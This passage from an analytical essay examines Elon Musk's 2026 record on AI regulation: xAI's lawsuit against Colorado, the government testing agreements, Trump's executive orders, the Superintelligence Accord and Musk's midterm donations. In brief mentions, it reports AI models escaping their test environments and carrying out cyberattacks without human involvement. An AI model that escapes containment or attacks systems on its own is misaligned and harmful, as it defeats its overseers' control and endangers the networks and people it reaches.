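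xAI also quoted with approval the White House's complaint about a "patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" and its call for a "minimally burdensome national standard". SB 1047 would have been one piece of that patchwork. As xAI itself noted, Congress had not enacted any national framework, so striking down state laws would have left nothing in their place. Lawyers use whatever arguments are available, and Musk may never have considered what these would do to a safety law. Still, in 2024 he wanted one state to regulate frontier models, and in 2026 his company told a court that state-by-state regulation was a threat to American innovation.

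### The Justice Department joins in

On 24 April the Justice Department asked to join the case on xAI's side, and the judge agreed the same day. It was the first time the department had intervened against a state's AI rules, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*. The department's case was narrower than xAI's and relied on equal protection alone, according to *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026). It argued that the law pushed developers to discriminate in order to even out results, and openly permitted discrimination in favour of diversity. In a Justice Department press release (2026), Assistant Attorney General Harmeet Dhillon said it was illegal to make AI companies "infect their products with woke DEI ideology".

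Colorado offered little resistance. Its attorney general, Phil Weiser, had called the law "really problematic" the previous August and agreed temporarily not to enforce it. A magistrate judge approved that arrangement on 27 April and extended it to any replacement the legislature might pass that session. Polis signed a replacement on 14 May. The new law covers automated tools that influence consequential decisions and relies on transparency and consumer rights, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). It drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains, and takes effect in January 2027.

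xAI got most of what it wanted without winning anything in court. The docket in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* had no ruling on the merits by mid-November 2026, and the case was still open. How much credit the company deserves is another matter. Polis had asked for changes when he signed the original law, and by xAI's own account a working group he convened had proposed removing the discrimination duty on 17 March, three weeks before the company sued. An analysis on LexBlog names the working group and pressure from business as the main causes of the rewrite, and concludes that the lawsuit and the federal government mostly made it happen faster.

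In July xAI brought a similar free-speech challenge in Minnesota, against a ban on "nudification" tools, which produce realistic nude images from ordinary photographs. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, the judge refused to suspend the ban, mainly because the company had waited nearly three months to sue, and xAI appealed. None of the three state laws was a catastrophic-risk rule, so all three suits fit the defence, even if some of the arguments in the Colorado case do not.

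### The testing agreement

On 5 May 2026, between the Colorado stay and the new Colorado law, xAI agreed to let CAISI test its models before release. Google DeepMind and Microsoft signed similar agreements the same day. CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, may also keep testing models after release, and developers may provide versions with some or all safeguards removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. This lets testers see what a model can do when safeguards don't block its responses.

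The agreements do not give CAISI the power to stop a model's release. Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026) notes that officials are not blocking releases. SB 1047, by contrast, would have prohibited some releases. xAI signed about 20 months after Anthropic and OpenAI. Google and Microsoft were just as late, but Musk, unlike the people who run those companies, had spent a decade asking for government oversight.

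### The order Trump declined to sign

Two weeks later the White House was ready to make pre-release testing more formal because of Mythos, an Anthropic model so good at finding software weaknesses that the company had refused to release it publicly. Officials worried about what such a model could do to banks, hospitals and government networks. They spent weeks negotiating an executive order and invited technology executives to watch Trump sign it on 21 May.

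Under the draft, companies could voluntarily give national security agencies access to their most powerful models for up to 90 days before release. It would also have set up a coordinated response to AI-enabled attacks on critical infrastructure, with the Treasury in a leading role. To reassure opponents, the draft stated that it created no licensing or approval requirement. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated their support. Companies had reportedly lobbied to shorten the 90 days to 14.

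Trump cancelled the ceremony a few hours before it was due to start, when some of the executives were already on their way. "I didn't like certain aspects of it. I postponed it," he told reporters. He added that he did not want to endanger America's lead over China.

The draft order was a catastrophic-risk rule by SB 1047's standard, since the bill also covered major cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, but it was far weaker than the bill. Anyone who thought California should pass SB 1047 should have found the order easy to support, so it matters a good deal whether Musk helped to stop it.

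### What is known about Musk's part

According to Pigman, The Washington Post reported that last-minute calls from Musk, Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks persuaded Trump not to sign. Sacks, a venture capitalist, had been Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency until March and still had influence. Semafor, citing "people familiar with the matter", named the same three men and described a wider campaign that won over officials at the National Economic Council and on the vice president's staff. Kahn also says Musk took part in the lobbying, but his article relies on other press accounts and adds no independent support.

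"This is false," Musk wrote on X, adding that he still did not know what was in the order and that Trump had spoken to him only after declining to sign it. Meta said much the same about Zuckerberg.

Axios' more cautious *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* puts all three men's conversations with Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, but does not report what Musk said. That timing is compatible with Musk's denial if Trump decided early on Thursday and called him afterwards. Axios' source said the main reason for the delay was Trump's own dislike of regulation, and that Sacks "hated" the order too.

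The evidence that Sacks influenced Trump is much stronger. Politico reported that he called Trump on Thursday morning to warn that the review would slow innovation and might one day become mandatory. He had also argued in public that month that pre-release approvals were "solving a problem that didn't really exist". None of these reports quotes Musk opposing the order, in public or in private. It is established that Trump pulled out, citing competition with China, and that he and Musk spoke at around that time. The claim that Musk spoke to him beforehand and helped change his mind rests entirely on anonymous sources whose motives are not publicly known. Several outlets reported it, which makes it more credible, but they may have talked to the same few people. One official told Axios that "everyone hates each other in the political tech space", so personal hostility may have affected the sources'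 accounts.

If the reports are right, Musk can no longer defend himself by distinguishing between kinds of rules. Sacks could consistently object that a voluntary review might become compulsory, but Musk could not, because he had endorsed a bill whose requirements were compulsory from the start. Axios also heard more technical concerns about the Treasury's expertise and about whether a company could share a model with allied governments during the 90 days. A supporter of safety testing could reasonably have asked Trump to fix such problems first, but Musk can't easily use that excuse because he has said he did not know what was in the order.

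If Musk's denial is true, the defence holds, but he was a rather inattentive advocate who had warned of human extinction for years and had not found out what the order would do. Axios had published details of it earlier that week, and it was the administration's most serious attempt so far to examine frontier models before release. Meanwhile, the Future of Life Institute, which Musk had once funded, was publicising a poll in which 79 percent of Republican voters wanted the government to test models before release.

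### The order Trump signed

Trump signed a new version on 2 June, without a ceremony. It asks companies to share their most advanced models with the government for up to 30 days before release, and participation is again voluntary. The director of the National Security Agency leads the process of deciding which models qualify (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order*). The order also directs several agencies to create a clearinghouse where AI companies and the operators of power grids and hospitals can find and fix software vulnerabilities (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). The White House insisted that it was "NOT conducting oversight of all new models". Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order.

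Democratic senator Mark Warner also welcomed Trump's order, but complained that the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled". Warner was only partly right, because Trump did not restore what he had repealed. Biden had required companies to report the results of their own tests, whereas Trump's order lets the government examine the models itself if the companies agree. The government could learn more that way.

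Stopping the May order delayed the policy by only 12 days, whoever was responsible. The review period fell from 90 days to 30 during that time, but companies had been pressing for a shorter one before Trump took any of the disputed calls.

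## The September 2026 call for a slowdown and Musk's midterm donations

On 29 July 2026, eight weeks after Trump signed the June order, *Musk plans massive push for GOP in midterms* (Isenstadt, 2026) reported that Musk was bringing back America PAC to help Republicans keep control of Congress. On 12 September, Musk backed a competitor's call to slow down AI development. Trump rejected the idea the next day, and Musk kept donating to elect Republicans. By the end of the campaign, he had given about half a billion dollars, up from roughly $290 million in 2024.

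### The break with Trump and the return to giving

In May 2025 Musk said he would do "a lot less" political spending in future. He added, "I think I've done enough" (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘I’ve done enough’*). A month later he fell out publicly with Trump over the budget bill and suggested a third party to compete with the Republicans.

The two men had largely made up by the autumn, and by the end of 2025 Musk was giving to Republicans again. In January 2026 he gave $10 million to support Nate Morris, a Senate candidate in Kentucky who later left the race for a job in the Trump administration. By July Musk was discussing with Trump's team how he could help in the midterms. According to Isenstadt, the plan was for America PAC to knock on doors, send mail and buy digital advertisements to bring out conservatives who often skip midterm elections, leaving other Republican groups free to focus on television.

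Republican super PACs and party committees already had over $300 million more than their Democratic equivalents, and Trump's own super PAC held another $400 million. But the party was unpopular because voters were unhappy about prices and the war with Iran. America PAC started small, spending a little over $800,000 in August, most of it in Texas and Maine, according to CBS News' *Elon Musk-backed super PAC reports $800,000 in first burst of midterm spending*.

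### The call to slow down

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, on 12 September. He wrote that the industry had to slow the pace at which it made its models more capable. *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026) reports that Amodei was worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems until companies can no longer control the result. He cited recent cyberattacks that OpenAI's models had carried out together without human involvement.

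Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access inside the company. He also asked Washington for an antitrust waiver, since competitors who agree to hold back their products may be breaking competition law. Altman and Musk both backed him that day. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Altman said OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment, but describes Musk only as agreeing.

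There is less reason to suspect Musk of trying to hinder OpenAI here than when he endorsed SB 1047, which OpenAI opposed, because this time the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were asking for restraint themselves. The position also had wider support in the industry. In July, 1,134 employees of AI laboratories had signed a letter asking the government to build the means to pace development. Days before the essay, OpenAI's chief scientist had said that no laboratory had solved alignment (making AI systems reliably do what people intend) well enough to keep scaling at full speed.

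By agreeing with Amodei, Musk also moved away from his position when he launched xAI in 2023. He argued then that competition keeps AI companies honest and that "a little bit" of slowing was acceptable. The 2026 call was for competitors to coordinate and for the whole industry to slow down.

Trump answered on Sunday from his golf resort in Doonbeg, Ireland. He told reporters that the United States was ahead of China, that he wanted to keep it there, and that "whoever wins with AI wins". He conceded that "we can put guardrails", but complained of "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen". Three days earlier he had dismissed fears of human extinction outright. Trump was now dismissing the concerns of Musk, a major funder of his party who had voiced that fear for over a decade.

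### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump gave a lunch for technology executives and had six of them sign a document called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Musk signed for xAI. The others were Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out what the accord asks of companies that train and deploy frontier models:

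- They should monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and after release, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical threats, and make sure that it does not break into systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team should check that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator should assess the same controls.
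- An independent committee of the board should receive reports from all of these people and make sure problems get fixed.

The clause about break-ins followed a series of incidents in which models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI got out of their test environments. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

The accord is voluntary and creates no legal duties. It says only that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations. Trump called it "morally binding", and Kinnard (2026), in *'We can't stifle it'*, reports that he said the same day that AI leaders "have to self-police". Amodei told reporters that the accord was "a start". David Sacks, who had opposed the May order, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, took this to mean that Sacks thought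 the job was done.

The accord's outside audits resemble those in SB 1047, but the bill would have made them compulsory. Under the accord, the auditors report to the company's own board. Even xAI's testing agreement with CAISI goes further in one way, because it lets government staff examine the models.

None of the accord's four layers limits how fast a company may improve its models. Amodei had asked for such a limit, and Musk had endorsed it 17 days earlier. Basu sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves*." Signing was still reasonable for someone who wanted a slowdown and could not get one, and Amodei also signed. The accord also easily meets the standard Musk set for AI rules in 2023, that all or most of the parties should agree to them.

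On the day of the signing, Trump also ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Five days later, Musk said his AI company would change its name to SpaceXSI, according to Constantin (2026) in *Elon Musk says SpaceXAI will be renamed SpaceXSI after Trump’s AI order*.

### Where the money went

The public learned how much Musk was giving only on 12 October, a month after the slowdown call. ABC News' *Elon Musk quietly becomes biggest known donor in midterm contests* (2026) put his donations since July at more than $276 million, a figure that America PAC's spokesman confirmed. Shortly before the election the New York Times published a fuller count, drawn from federal, tax and state records, of everything Musk had disclosed since January 2025. It came to $474 million:

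| Recipient | Musk's gifts ($ million) |
|---|---|
| America PAC | 216 |
| Senate Leadership Fund, the main super PAC for Senate Republicans | 168 |
| Congressional Leadership Fund, which backs House Republicans | 30 |
| Other Republican groups and candidates | 44 |
| State efforts in Michigan, Texas and Wisconsin | 16 |
| Total | 474 |

Only Michael Bloomberg, who funded his own 2020 presidential campaign, had spent more than Musk in one election cycle. According to Stanciuc, the newspaper thought its total was almost certainly too low. The total leaves out the dark money Musk had also given, and the federal records stopped at 14 October.

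Filings in December covered the missing weeks and showed another $40.9 million, which brings the total to about $515 million, according to Porter (2026), in *Jaw-Dropping Scale of Musk’s Election Failure Revealed*. Bloomberg's total, reported in Political Wire's *Elon Musk Gave Record $486 Million to Super PACs* (2026), is $29 million lower. The difference comes from the counts made before the December filings. The New York Times had counted $474 million, while Sataua (2026), in *Elon Musk went from ‘dark MAGA’ to ‘not MAGA’*, gave $445 million. Adding $41 million to each produces the two later totals. The state efforts could account for up to $16 million of the gap.

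America PAC also refunded $20 million to Musk after the election. By the same arithmetic, neither total appears to subtract this refund, so his net disclosed giving was between $466 million and $495 million.

Most of the increase over 2024 went to the Republican Party's congressional super PACs. Musk's giving to the Senate Leadership Fund grew from at most $12 million to $168 million. America PAC got about $234 million, counting the late payments and subtracting the refund, a little less than the $250 million he gave it in 2024. The congressional super PACs exist to win majorities, and America PAC's spokesman similarly said the money was meant to give Republicans "a fighting chance to defy history".

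Other AI money in these elections was openly spent on candidates chosen for their views on AI. Leading the Future, a super PAC that Andreessen Horowitz and Brockman help to fund, supports candidates of either party who favour light national rules. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, whose allied super PACs support candidates who want stronger rules. Musk's largest gifts went to groups that choose candidates for being Republicans.

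### Giving after Trump's refusal

ABC News reports only that Musk gave the $276 million since July, so it is unclear how much of it he gave before he endorsed the slowdown. The December filings show that he paid America PAC $37.8 million in two instalments after 14 October. By then he had known Trump's answer for at least a month and had signed an accord that brought no slowdown.

Musk had an ordinary reason not to stop then. America PAC was in the middle of a canvassing campaign, and cutting off its money three weeks before the vote could have wasted much of what he had already spent. But that is also when a party finds it hardest to ignore a donor, and America PAC did not need all of the money, since the refund came to more than half of those last two payments.

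Trump was also not on the ballot, and Republicans in Congress did not all share his view of AI rules. Nearly every Republican senator had voted in 2025 to strike the moratorium on state laws. Someone who wanted AI regulation could therefore have supported particular Republicans without contradicting himself. It is harder to defend giving $168 million to a fund that seeks a Republican Senate majority under a president who thinks AI companies should police themselves. The accord left any binding rules to later legislation, so the Congress that Musk was spending to elect would have had to write them.

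Musk might also have thought that his donations would get him a hearing on AI, and perhaps they did. But Amodei, whom Basu describes as a "MAGA bogeyman", a hate figure for Trump's movement, sat at the same table on 29 September and signed the same document. The accord shows no sign that half a billion dollars bought Musk more influence over AI policy than Amodei had.

Musk appears to have pressed Trump less hard over the pace of AI than over the national debt. In their 2025 quarrel over the debt, Musk campaigned against Trump's main bill, claimed that Trump would have lost the election without him, and talked about founding a party. He thinks AI could kill everyone, but his response to its pace was to side publicly with a competitor and then send America PAC another $37.8 million.

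The size of the gifts is weaker evidence of Musk's priorities than it would be for other donors. He was worth around a trillion dollars that autumn, so $515 million was about 0.05 percent of his wealth, equivalent to $50 for a person with $100,000. He could have funded another cause on the same scale without spending less on electing Republicans.

### The result, and Musk's explanation

The largest share went to Texas, where almost all the money Musk gave the Senate Leadership Fund effectively went to help Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate for the Senate. *Elon Musk gave $158 million to Senate GOP group helping Paxton* (Birenbaum and Serrano, 2026) describes the fund's advertisements for Paxton as taking over the airwaves. Including America PAC's spending, the New York Times counted about $212 million from Musk in support of Paxton, or 45 percent of all the money in its count.

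Paxton lost to James Talarico, the first Democrat elected to the Senate from Texas since 1988 (Cobler, 2026, *Talarico flips Texas Senate seat in historic Democratic breakthrough*). Republicans lost control of both the House and the Senate. According to a BBC count that Porter cites, 44 of the 106 candidates Musk backed lost. More than half of them therefore won, but the count gives Paxton the same weight as a candidate who received a tiny fraction of the money.

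Musk talked about the defeat on 18 November at the DealBook Summit, a New York Times conference. He said he felt "pretty foolish about having spent so much money and not seeing much for it", though he added that the result might have been much worse without him. He also said that he would probably spend less if he could do it again, and that he was "not MAGA".

Commander (2026), in *Elon Musk Says "I’m not MAGA" following devastating GOP midterm losses*, reports that Musk said he spent the money to prevent a Democratic "supermajority" across the White House, the Senate and the House. He said he did not want a Republican one either and believed in checks and balances. This explanation fits the facts poorly, because the presidency was not up for election in 2026 and Republicans already held the White House and both chambers. The surest way to get more checks and balances was to let Democrats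 win a chamber. He may have been thinking of 2028.

Musk had a more personal reason to prefer a Republican Congress. Democrats have promised sweeping investigations into his businesses and his ties to Trump when they take over in January 2027. Trump said before the vote that he would protect Musk if that happened.
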